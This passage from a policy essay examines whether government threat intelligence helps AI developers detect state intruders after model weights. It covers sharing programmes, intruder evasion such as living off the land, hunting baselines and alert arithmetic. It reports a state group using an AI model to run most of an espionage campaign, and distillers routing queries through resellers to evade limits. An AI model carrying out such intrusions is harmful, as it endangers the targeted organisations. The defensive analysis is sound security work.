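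The recovery is also smaller than the 10.3 million total makes it look. That total is the sum of AIS's three collections, and the platform's share works out at about 4.4 million items in each of the two large ones, presumably the same items counted twice. Without the platform's items, the 2024 total is about 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million the year before. That remainder, about a seventh of the headline figure, came from all other contributors, including every government agency. In 2024, at least, the government's main public exchange mostly passed one private company's data to other companies.

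DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that, according to federal and private participants, most indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. The auditors had made the same complaint two years earlier. In the 2022 audit, they also could not confirm CISA's claim that the number of indicators had grown by 162 percent between 2019 and 2020.

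CISA has since added a score that helps participants filter out doubtful indicators. Officials told the auditors in 2025 that participants minded the number of indicators less than the difficulty of finding those relevant to their own industry. The private companies that responded to the auditors that year called AIS useful, but only ten of the 135 participants the auditors contacted replied, and those that valued the service were probably more likely to do so.

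The auditors could not compare AIS's benefits with its costs in any detail either. CISA spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but had no detailed breakdown of that spending, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. By 2025 CISA put the cost of running AIS at about $1 million a month.

CISA also had a program for classified indicators, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which is more relevant to what only government knows. Approved commercial providers received the indicators and used them to protect their customers, who never saw the indicators. CISA shared 1,347 classified indicators through the program in 2019, 13,163 in 2020 and 2,315 in 2023. CISA shut the program down in December 2023 and shared none in 2024. It had concluded that classified indicators were "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed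 successes warranted".

This is probably the strongest public evidence against the value of secret indicators, because it comes from an agency that had used them for years and had an interest in showing that they worked. But the word "assumed" suggests that CISA never measured the successes. The conclusion also applies to only one expensive way of delivering the information. NSA's protective DNS service likewise applies secret knowledge on a company's behalf without handing over the list, and NSA has continued it. Both programs use technical indicators, whereas the Democratic National Committee learned something simpler and more important from its warning, that a particular group was in its network.

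### When the developer knows first

AI developers can also give intelligence to governments. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic noticed the activity in its own usage data in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, closed the accounts, notified affected organizations and brought in the authorities.

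The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic could see much of this because the group had given its instructions to the model and received the results from it. An intelligence agency would normally need an intercept or a seized server to see as much. For a time, Anthropic may have known more about break-ins at government agencies than the agencies did.

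Anthropic's knowledge was also limited, because it could see only what the group did through its model. The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so Anthropic could not assume that every reported success was real. Several security researchers complained that the public report contained no technical indicators, without which other organizations could not search their own records for the group. Anthropic may have given these indicators privately to the authorities and the victims.

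The episode strengthens the case for a regular exchange between developers and agencies, since each has information the other wants. It provides little evidence about whether agencies could warn Anthropic of a theft of its own weights, because the group was an Anthropic customer.

### A record that would answer the question

Mandiant counts warnings but doesn't show where the information behind them originated. The case histories do show this, but only for a few intrusions that happened to become public. Feed comparisons and audits cover the quality and quantity of data, with little on whether anyone used it to find an intruder. It is reasonable to believe from this evidence that agencies sometimes discover intrusions that victims have missed, but the evidence is too limited to estimate how often.

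Agencies could count the intrusions they know of that victims miss. For each intrusion, they would need to record when they first learned of it, whether the information came from their own collection or from another victim, when they told the affected company, and whether the company already knew. The company would then need to confirm or reject the warning. Yearly totals would be enough for the public and would reveal very little about sources.

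DCISE could run a simpler test, partly with data it already holds. Contractors' mandatory incident reports often contain the intruder's domains and addresses, and DCISE could check how many of these the government already had on the day each report arrived. Suppose contractors reported 200 hostile domains in a year, and agencies had already known of 30 and sent 10 of those to members. The government would have known of 15 percent of the domains and shared 5 percent. If it knew of many but shared few, the problem would lie in releasing information rather than collecting it.

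This test covers only intrusions that contractors eventually found. To cover the ones they missed, NSA could search past lookups from its protective DNS service for newly identified hostile domains, notify the companies concerned, and count how many then found an intruder they had not known about. In related academic work, Ethembabaoglu, Hermans and colleagues matched indicators from two leading commercial vendors against records of real network traffic to see how attackers behaved before and after the indicators were published. The same method could show how often DCISE's indicators appear in members' traffic.

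The totals for AI developers would be tiny because there are so few developers. If agencies gave the leading developers no warnings in a year, it could mean that no state had broken in, that the agencies had missed an intrusion, or that they knew of one and could not disclose it. Results from defense contractors would be a better guide, since many of the same states target both groups, although different teams may pursue contractors' drawings and developers' model weights.

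## Would shared intelligence expose a top-tier operation?

An agency's warning helps a developer detect an intruder only if it leads to something the developer can find in its own network. When a state breaks into dozens of companies in much the same way, traces from one victim can expose the intruder at the next. But if a top-tier operation targets a single developer, there may be no earlier traces to share.

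### Why indicators stop working

*Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) ranks an intruder's traces in a "Pyramid of Pain", where pain is the trouble it takes the intruder to change them. The table lists the traces from easiest to hardest to change.

| What defenders look for | What the intruder must do to avoid a match | Chance of matching something innocent |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Change anything in the file | Almost none |
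| Internet address | Use another server or hijacked device | Some, because many users may share an address |
| Domain | Register another name | Some |
| Traces on computers or the network, such as the rhythm of a program's messages | Change how the program works | Higher, because harmless software may leave similar traces |
| Tools | Write or obtain other software | Higher, because administrators use some of the same tools |
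| TTPs | Learn to work in a different way | Usually the highest |

Indicators that intruders can easily change are still worth having, because intruders do not always change them. Paine gives the example of APT33, a state-sponsored group that attacks energy companies, manufacturers and governments with fairly simple methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and industry partners compiled and shared indicators of the group's activity, which Paine considers an effective tool against it.

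More careful groups leave less evidence that other defenders can use. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, describe investigations of the hidden program, which went unnoticed for more than a year on average. They found no domain or copy of the program that the intruders had used against more than one victim. After one victim had begun investigating, the intruders installed a copy with a timer that kept it silent until a date months away.

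Shared information still helped. Yoder and colleagues found that searching for characteristic patterns inside the program was the best way to detect it, and several of Mandiant's customers discovered it by searching their backups for these patterns. This worked because the intruders kept modifying one basic program. If a state wrote a new program for a single developer, nobody could prepare such a search in advance.

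IP addresses have become less useful too. In April 2026, agencies from ten countries said that most China-linked groups now hide behind networks of hijacked home routers, cameras and similar devices. One such network infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024, according to NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026). Several groups may share a network, and their traffic usually exits through a device in the target's region. An address reported by one victim may therefore belong to an ordinary household, and a developer that blocks it might cut off an employee who works from home. Mandiant found that an address can remain in such a network for as little as 31 days, according to Computer Weekly.

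Many intruders also avoid bringing their own software. They log in with a stolen password and use the administration tools already on the machine, a technique called "living off the land". Those tools are legitimate, so there is no malicious file whose hash could be put on a list.

If an intruder enters through a flaw that no defender knows about, nobody can have an indicator for the entry, although his later actions may still be visible. A recruited employee may not need a flaw or a stolen password. The evidence against him might be a payment or a meeting abroad, which the developer's security tools could not detect but an intelligence agency might.

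### What the Volt Typhoon advisories gave defenders

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, relying mostly on legitimate tools already in their systems, a technique called "living off the land". US agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The agencies published detailed hunting advice, so the case shows what shared intelligence can do against an intruder who leaves few simple indicators.

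In May 2023, NSA and other US agencies, with partners from four allied countries, published *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land to Evade Detection*. It gave defenders a machine-readable file of indicators, names of malicious files, common types of hijacked router, and many of the commands the intruders had typed. It also warned that administrators use many of the same commands, so a match might be harmless.

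A Windows network usually keeps its account names and scrambled passwords in a central database. Volt Typhoon copied this database with a built-in Windows tool, took the copy away and probably cracked the passwords on its own computers. It could then log in as a legitimate user, and antivirus software would have nothing to find. But Windows logs the copying, and these log entries were one of the more useful clues because they can show where the copy went. A copy in a folder for temporary files is suspicious, so defenders could look for that even if they had never seen the intruder's domain or address.

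A second advisory in February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, recommended these logs partly because they remain on a machine longer than ordinary security logs. The agencies told defenders to assume that the intruders had been inside for a long time. They also told them to look for deleted logs and for one user logging in from two distant places within a short time.

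The group made simple searches unreliable. It sent its traffic through hijacked routers near the victim and selectively deleted logs. Some of its commands have abbreviated forms, so a search for the exact text could miss a command with the same effect. The group studied each victim's staff and security beforehand, and may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. If so, a rule that looked for logins between midnight and four in the morning would have missed the sessions it held during the day.

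By the time of the second advisory, the agencies had found signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years, so it must have entered those networks by early 2019, about four years before the first advisory. The agencies based the second advisory on their investigations at organizations the group had broken into. The group adapted its methods to each victim but typically followed the same sequence in the intrusions they identified, so hunting advice drawn from some victims could help others. An operation against a single target would not reveal this kind of pattern.

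CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) reports that defenders rarely detect the agency's red teams when they use publicly known living-off-the-land techniques. In many cases the organization had no record of normal activity, or its tools produced more alerts than its analysts could handle. Such an organization would probably gain more from better logs and fewer false alarms than from another intelligence report.

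### How the chance of a warning depends on earlier victims

A simple model shows why the number of victims matters so much. Suppose an intruder attacks organizations one after another, and each has a probability *p* of detecting him and sharing something useful in time to help the next ones. Victim number *n* gets no warning only if all *n* − 1 earlier victims fail to provide one. Its chance of a warning is therefore:

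1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If *p* is 10 percent, the first victim has no chance of a warning, the second has a 10 percent chance, and the twentieth has an 86 percent chance.

Now suppose government has an independent chance *q* of seeing the operation by other means, such as reading the intruders' messages, and warning the target in time. The chance of a warning from either source becomes:

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

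The table uses *p* = 10 percent and *q* = 20 percent. Both values are purely illustrative.

| Victim | Chance of a warning from earlier victims | Chance with government's own sources added |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0% | 20% |
| 2nd | 10% | 28% |
| 5th | 34% | 48% |
| 10th | 61% | 69% |
| 20th | 86% | 89% |

The government's own sources raise the chance of a warning by 20 percentage points for the first victim but only 3 for the twentieth, which would probably have heard from another victim anyway. An operation built for one developer has no earlier victims, so only the government's own sources could warn its target, with probability *q*. Sharing wouldn't help much even if a state attacked the leading developers one after another, because there are too few of them. The sixth would have a 41 percent chance of a warning from the first five.

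Most of the formula's assumptions make information sharing look more effective than it is. The formula treats each victim's chance of detecting the intruder as independent of the others', but companies that use the same security product may all miss the same intruder. Suppose half of all operations are invisible to every victim, and in the other half each victim has a 20 percent chance of giving a warning. The average is still 10 percent, but the twentieth victim's chance of receiving a warning falls from 86 to 49 percent.

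The formula also holds only if a warning from one victim is useful to the next. If the intruder changes domains and programs so often that only a tenth of the warnings match anything, *p* is effectively 1 percent, and the twentieth victim has a 17 percent chance of getting a useful warning. If the intruder attacks all twenty on the same night, none can warn the others in time.

A realistic value of *q* could be quite low, because an agency has to see the operation, recognize which developer is the target, and be able to release a warning in time. If each of these steps has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, *q* is 12.5 percent. A developer that receives a warning must still find the intruder.

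However, few operations are likely to be entirely new, because the people behind them have worked on other targets and keep some of their habits. If a developer can recognize one of those habits, information from earlier victims can still help it. A target's chance of a warning is exactly *q* only when no habits carry over from earlier operations.

### Hunting without an indicator

Hunters with no indicator can start from what an intruder would have to do. Anyone stealing model weights over a network has to reach a machine that can read them, get permission to read them and move a large amount of data out. Each step can leave traces, even if the intruder's software and addresses are new.

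Yoder and colleagues recommend hunting for BRICKSTORM in the internet connections of devices such as firewalls. These devices have a separate address for administration, and from that address they should contact the internet only to download updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer. Hunters first need to list all such devices, because companies often forget that they own some of them. They can then collect the devices' connections from the network logs and remove those that go to the manufacturers. Any remaining connections deserve investigation, whether or not anyone has seen the destination before.

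Most behavior is harder to judge, so hunters get many false alarms, as the analysts in the earlier login example did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argues that the false alarm rate limits how well an intrusion detection system can work. He attributes this to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it.

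Suppose a developer's office network records a million remote sessions a year, and an intruder is responsible for 20 of them. A detection rule that flags 90 percent of the intruder's sessions and only 0.1 percent of legitimate ones would produce 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the alerts would be real. Catching all 20 hostile sessions would barely change that share, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise the share to about 15 percent. At the original rate, analysts who have dismissed 500 alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one without looking closely.

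Hunters can reduce false alerts by combining signs, as Paine suggests. Suppose 90 percent of the intruder's flagged sessions, but only 1 percent of the legitimate ones, came soon after someone gave the account new permissions. If the rule requires both signs, about 16 real alerts and 10 false ones remain. But it is hard to find signs that do not occur together in innocent activity. An administrator setting up a new system, for example, might show both.

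A quieter network has a similar effect. If an isolated enclave for model weights has only 10,000 sessions a year, 20 of them hostile, the original rule produces 18 real alerts and 10 false ones.

### What normal looks like around model weights

To recognize suspicious behavior, hunters need a baseline, a record of what is normal on their own network. A defense contractor's baseline would be a poor guide for an AI developer. At a contractor that builds radars, engineers mostly open drawings and documents, and a program may use the same systems for years, so if 2 terabytes leave the design server at night, something is probably wrong.

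At an AI developer, such a transfer might be routine. During training, computers regularly save copies of the model, which can each take up terabytes. Other programs load these copies to test them, train them further or answer users' questions. Many of these jobs run automatically at night, and researchers keep adding new ones. Threat hunters therefore learn less from the size and time of a transfer than from whether it has an explanation.

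The table gives some plausible examples. The details would differ between developers.

| What hunters check | Likely to be normal | Worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the weights | An approved program running a scheduled job | A personal account, or a program with no matching job |
| Where copies go | Computers assigned to that job | A machine with no role in training, testing or serving the model |
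| How the reading happens | A server loads the whole model when it starts | Someone reads small pieces over weeks that add up to the whole model |
| Who requests decryption keys | A server that is starting up | A server that should be switched off |
| How much data leaves | Output rises and falls with the number of users | Output rises but use does not |

Baselines are easiest to establish on computers that only handle user requests, because these computers do the same few things repeatedly. Baselines are harder to establish on research computers, where someone testing a new way to compress a model may read all its weights, write a smaller copy and move it to an unfamiliar machine, much as a thief would. To tell the difference, hunters may have to ask the researcher or require people to register such experiments in advance. A researcher recruited by a foreign state could also use such an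 experiment as cover.

Contractors' experience is more useful for the steps before an intruder reaches the weights. The BRICKSTORM intruders targeted technology companies as well as law firms, read the email of developers and administrators, and downloaded source code. An AI developer could run the same hunts on its office network and edge devices. For activity around the weights themselves, the best comparisons would come from other developers.

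### Does AI make indicators expire sooner?

AI can help attackers more quickly replace the traces that are easy to change. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May, the group added that AI-assisted coding had sped up the development of attack infrastructure and of malware that changes its own form. Mandiant also mentions malware that tries to avoid detection by querying a language model while it runs.

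These observations make it plausible that indicators now expire sooner, but they do not measure how much sooner. Mandiant had already found in 2024 that some addresses lasted only a month, and intruders could always change a file's hash without AI. To measure the effect, researchers could record when defenders first see each domain and file and when intruders stop using it. They could then compare intruder groups that use AI heavily with similar groups that do not.

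Faster attacks may matter more than shorter-lived indicators. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, an AI model carried out most of the operation. If an intruder can attack 20 victims in a week instead of a year, fewer of them can warn the others in time. This lowers *p* even if every victim detects intrusions as well as before.

AI may also help attackers find unknown flaws. In May 2026 the Google group said it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with an exploit for an unknown flaw and believed AI had helped develop the exploit. The attacker, a criminal, planned to use it against many victims, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit. A state that saved such an exploit for use against a single AI developer would give defenders fewer chances to find it.

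Defenders can use AI too. CISA and its partners recommend automated tools, including machine learning, that continually compare all logs with the organization's baseline. NCSC suggests that larger or more threatened organizations investigate machine learning for spotting anomalies at the network's edge. Neither recommendation is evidence that such tools catch top-tier intruders, and Paine cautions that machine-learning detection tends to produce more false alarms and requires better-trained analysts.

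Language models could take over some of the analysts' work. If each of the 1,018 alerts in the earlier calculation takes half an hour to investigate, one person needs about three months to investigate them all. A model could collect the user's login history and the matching job records for every alert, leaving a person to decide the doubtful cases. Hunters could then examine weaker signs than they have time for now. But a model cannot examine logs that nobody kept, and if it wrongly dismisses the one real alert, a person may never see it.

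### Should detection or design carry the load?

The case for detection is that a theft takes many steps and the intruder can make a mistake at any of them. The developer also knows its own network and can lay traps in it, which gives it some advantage even over an attacker nobody has seen before. Monitoring may also be the only way to discover a design flaw, such as an enclave output limit that has failed unnoticed, before the weights are gone.

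People who would rely on design can answer that this asks too much of hunters, while an output limit does not depend on recognizing the intruder. In a top-tier operation, the intruder may have practiced on a copy of the developer's equipment and learned which alerts its tools produce. CISA and its partners say there is "no foolproof solution to fully prevent or detect" living off the land.

However, an output limit mostly gives the developer more time to detect a theft. In the earlier example, an intruder who stayed well below the limit needed about 230 days to copy the weights. The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, which would be more than enough. Halving the limit would stretch the theft to about 460 days. An enclave should be much easier to monitor than the neglected devices on which BRICKSTORM ran, so detection there might take far less time. But the developer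 still has to estimate its detection time to choose the limit, and if it cannot detect a slow theft at all, a low limit only delays the loss.

Exercises could show how much a warning helps hunters. A government red team would try to steal a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, using domains and software it had never used before. Before each exercise, the organizers would choose at random whether the developer's hunters received a short warning of the kind an agency could release. They would run some exercises with an output limit and some without, and record when the hunters noticed the theft and how much of the file the red team had taken by then.

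If the warning made little difference but the limit kept most of the file inside, the developer should spend any additional money on design. If hunters usually caught the team early only when they had a warning, intelligence would be very valuable, provided the developer received it. A few exercises could reveal only a large difference, though. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 20 percent from one of 40 percent would take about 80 exercises with a warning and 80 without, far more than anyone is likely to run.

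The exercises would also assume that the agency had something to release. Agencies could test this by reviewing the top-tier operations they eventually learned about. For each one, they would establish what they knew before the theft and what they could have released, then search the victim's stored records for matches. The results would probably be too favorable, because the review would leave out operations that nobody discovered. But if the agencies rarely had anything that matched even in known cases, developers would have good reason to put design first against the most capable states.

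## Can AI developers obtain this intelligence today?

As of late November 2026, any AI developer can get some threat information from the US government, and developers with Pentagon contracts can get more. But no public program exists to tell AI developers which states are trying to break into their networks, or how. Most of the government's recent work with developers concerns flaws in widely used software or what the developers' own models can do.

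### Why a Pentagon contract may not be enough

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That makes them contractors under the DIB CS Program's rule, which the eCFR text defines as any outside person or organization that has agreed, under any form of agreement, to do research for the department or supply it with goods or services. To join the program, however, a developer must also own or operate an unclassified system that handles covered defense information, and it can do a lot of work for the Pentagon without having one.

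| How the developer serves the Pentagon | Where the Pentagon's information sits | Can the developer join on this basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells ordinary access to a model, for use with public information | Nowhere, because the work involves no covered information | No |
| Installs its model on a classified military network | On the classified network | No, because a covered system is unclassified |
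| Lets a cloud company run the model for military users | On the cloud company's computers | Probably not, though the cloud company may qualify |
| Keeps controlled documents, such as a missile's maintenance manual, on its own server while adapting a model to them | On the developer's server | Yes |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large government cloud businesses, so they are more likely to qualify than a company that only makes models. Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers, if any, have joined.

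Joining might do little to protect the weights anyway. Members need written permission to use the government's information on anything other than covered systems. Suppose the developer in the last row keeps its missile manuals on one server and its weights on a separate research cluster. An intruder who wants the weights may never touch the server. Yet when DCISE sends the developer a hostile domain, the developer can search the server's records at once but needs permission before it searches the cluster's.

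NSA's services for contractors are easier to get, since any Pentagon contract or subcontract is enough. All four companies could presumably apply for the DNS filter, the scans of internet-facing systems and the exchange of non-public intelligence. The filter would be most useful on a developer's office network, because computers in an isolated enclave should not be looking up outside domains. The intelligence exchange could be more valuable, but NSA set it up to counter threats to the defense industry, and it is unclear how much of what it shares concerns the theft of AI models.

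A developer without a Pentagon contract can still join Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's free exchange, though in 2024 most of the indicators there came from one private company. The FBI can also call any company, as it called the Democratic National Committee in 2015, so a developer may get a warning once an agency knows it is a victim. But without a Pentagon contract, it lacks the routine reporting that might help it earlier.

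### When the contract ends

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows the risk of tying security support to a contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and some of the first court rulings that spring favored the company while others favored the government.

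The dispute had nothing to do with the security of Anthropic's network. It is unclear whether Anthropic was receiving threat information from the Pentagon at the time, so the dispute is not evidence that a developer lost any. But a member of the DIB CS Program in the same position could lose such information, because the program's rule requires a company that stops being a defense contractor to return or destroy the government's information if the government tells it to.

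A state that wants a developer's model weights has no reason to lose interest when the developer's Pentagon contract ends. Suppose DCISE warns the developer about a hostile domain in January, the contract ends in February, and the intruder first uses the domain against the developer in March. The developer may have had to delete the domain from its detection tools a few weeks before it would have triggered an alert.

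Developers that never wanted military work are in a similar position from the start. Their weights may be just as dangerous if stolen, but they have less access to warnings than a small defense supplier. This seems a good reason to base eligibility on what a company holds instead of what it sells to the Pentagon. The government would still need some legal control over how developers handle its information, but it could get that without buying anything from them. Members of the DIB CS Program already sign an information-sharing agreement separate from their contracts to supply goods and services, and an agency could offer developers something similar.

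### Channels for sharing information about AI

Several channels do exist for AI companies in particular. They differ in what they carry and in who learns something from whom.

| Channel | What flows through it | Main direction | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Information on threats involving AI | Among companies, and between them and government | Planned, with no known opening date |
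| CISA's AI playbook | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | Companies to CISA and its partners, and back | Voluntary guidance since January 2025 |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Advice on securing AI systems | Mostly NSA to companies | Open since 2023 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats, worrying capabilities | Developer to developer | Operating, with six members as of June |
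| Gold Eagle | Flaws in widely used software | AI developers and others to software makers | Launched in July 2026 |
| Government model testing | Access to models, and test results | Developers to government, with results back | Operating, under a center with no permanent head |

The AI-ISAC, which the Trump administration proposed in July 2025, would be the closest thing to a general channel for intelligence. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in early February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the center's status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no timeline. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he told the same industry audience the administration wanted to "get that relationship right". Officials have apparently announced nothing more definite since.

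A private organization already uses the name AI-ISAC. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) is a press release for this organization, which is based at an association of information-sharing groups in Florida. The organization is not the center in the federal plan, and joining it would not give a developer government intelligence.

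A new center may not be necessary. The information technology industry has had a sharing center, the IT-ISAC, for many years. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC welcomes the plan's interest in sharing but prefers to use existing centers. That would save time, and AI developers run much of the same office software and network equipment as other technology companies. It would help less with attacks on model weights, which few other members have experience with. A year after the government's plan, Hersman (2026) was still arguing for another new body, an "AI threat fusion center", in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*.

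CISA's playbook, published in the last week of the Biden administration, sets out voluntary processes for sharing information about AI security among agencies, companies and foreign partners (CISA, 2025). It is useful because participants can settle whom to call and what to tell them before an incident happens. But its usefulness depends on what participants share, and it does not commit any intelligence agency to look for threats to developers.

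NSA's AI Security Center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also serves defense contractors. The AI Security Center's best-known public work is guidance written with allied agencies, including a 2024 guide to deploying AI systems that recommends protecting model weights in hardware that limits who can read them. This advice applies whether or not a developer knows who the intruder is. Because the AI Security Center is part of an intelligence agency, it would also be well placed to warn developers, and it may do so privately.

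The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is the only one in the table that the leading developers built for themselves. No agency plays the role in it that DCISE plays for contractors, so members cannot compare their findings with intercepted messages. xAI was also not listed as a member in June.

### The government's warning about distillation

On September 8, 2026, CISA, NSA and the FBI published a warning for AI developers about adversarial distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models over millions of interactions. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

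The NSA, FBI and CISA warning about Chinese distillation campaigns is the best public example of US agencies giving AI developers threat intelligence. It names the adversaries and describes how they work. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that the Chinese companies buy subscriptions in bulk and send their questions through resellers, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions. Developers can look for accounts that use far more than an ordinary subscriber, and can subtly alter their answers to suspicious accounts so that the answers are less useful for training.

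The agencies also urged model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they observe. Suppose each of four providers investigates any customer who sends more than 10,000 questions a day. A distiller who needs 36,000 answers a day can send 9,000 questions through each provider without triggering an investigation. If the providers compare payment details and find that the four accounts belong to one customer, they will see that the total is well over 10,000. The agencies counted xAI's Grok among the targeted models, so the Forum's six members could not have assembled all the evidence on their own.

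But the warning is about people who use the models, so neither the usage patterns nor the resellers' names would help hunters find someone who breaks in and copies the weights. The agencies also dated the campaigns to at least late 2024, almost two years before the public warning. They may have told the developers sooner in private. If they did not, the warning was slow even for activity the developers could partly see themselves.

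### Fixing software and testing models

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". This broader aim would cover stolen weights, but the order's practical steps mostly deal with other things. Agencies are to give priority to defending national security, military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

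The order led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* stresses that companies take part voluntarily. If a developer's model finds a flaw in a program that thousands of banks use, Gold Eagle's staff check that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. They then send the report to the program's maker through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, and help decide which flaws to fix first. A White House official told CNN that one purpose was to stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

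AI developers use much of the same software as everyone else, so they benefit when its maker fixes a flaw. The fix may shut out a top-tier intruder who had been saving the flaw to use against them. But a developer learns from a flaw report only that someone could have broken in. To find out whether anyone did, it needs to know who has been exploiting the flaw, since when, and what they did next. Public descriptions of Gold Eagle concentrate on finding and fixing flaws. Companies also still have questions about liability and confidentiality when they share flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

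Model testing is less closely related to intelligence about intruders. Under the order, developers can give the government early access to advanced models, up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Testers might ask a model to find software flaws or plan an attack. The results show what a user or a thief could do with the model, which may be a reason to guard its weights more closely. They don't show whether an intruder is in the developer's network.

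The Commerce Department's CAISI has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It has been renamed twice since then, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In early November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a center with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Even if the center had the right expertise, it would be an unreliable provider of intelligence that developers need for years.

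On October 4 the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This could matter a good deal because he oversees the agencies that would have to collect intelligence on threats to developers, and he could raise its priority.

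So far, however, the force has mainly discussed what developers should tell the government. Under its charter, the force will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, and the force has 120 days to report to the president (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). At a meeting on November 12, one of its vice chairs described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 covers audits and controls on the models (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

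Mandatory reports might eventually help other developers, as contractors' reports help DCISE's members. An office would have to remove the victim's name, add what the intelligence agencies know and send out a warning. CISA has the most experience doing this for private companies outside the defense industry, but it has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could stumble without CISA.

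### Britain's arrangement

Britain makes at least one form of warning available more widely. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. It runs a free service called Early Warning, which British organizations can use without a defense contract.

An organization registers its domains and fixed internet addresses. The NCSC compares them with information from public, commercial and government sources, some of which nobody else has, and alerts the organization if it finds a match. For instance, if the NCSC learns that a hostile server has been receiving connections from a registered address, it can tell the address's owner. The organization doesn't have to receive or protect a secret list. AI developers with British companies, such as Google DeepMind in London, could presumably register their networks with the NCSC.

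The service is limited against the most capable states because it can warn a developer only if somebody has already linked the intruder's server to hostile activity, and it detects only what is visible from outside the network. Its eligibility rule is still a useful model for the United States, because eligibility depends on having a network in the country, not on selling to the military.

Britain separates this work from model testing, which its AI Security Institute does under agreements with several leading developers. A third body, the National Protective Security Authority, is part of the security service MI5 and advises companies on dishonest insiders and foreign recruitment. A British developer therefore has a recognized place to take each kind of problem, but none of these bodies promises to share everything the agencies know.

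### The 2015 act and its next expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies to private companies whether or not they have government contracts. It lets a company monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes even where wiretapping laws might otherwise prohibit it. The act also protects a company from lawsuits over sharing threat indicators or defensive measures, provided it shares them in the way the act prescribes. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

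The act clearly covers the domain or malicious program that an intruder used to get into a developer's network. It is less clear whether it covers distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Somebody who buys an ordinary subscription and trains a model on the answers may have done only that. The exclusion is harder to apply to somebody who uses stolen accounts or disguises their location to get around a block. Developers' lawyers could reasonably disagree about many campaigns that fall between these two cases, which helps explain why CNAS wants Congress to settle the matter.

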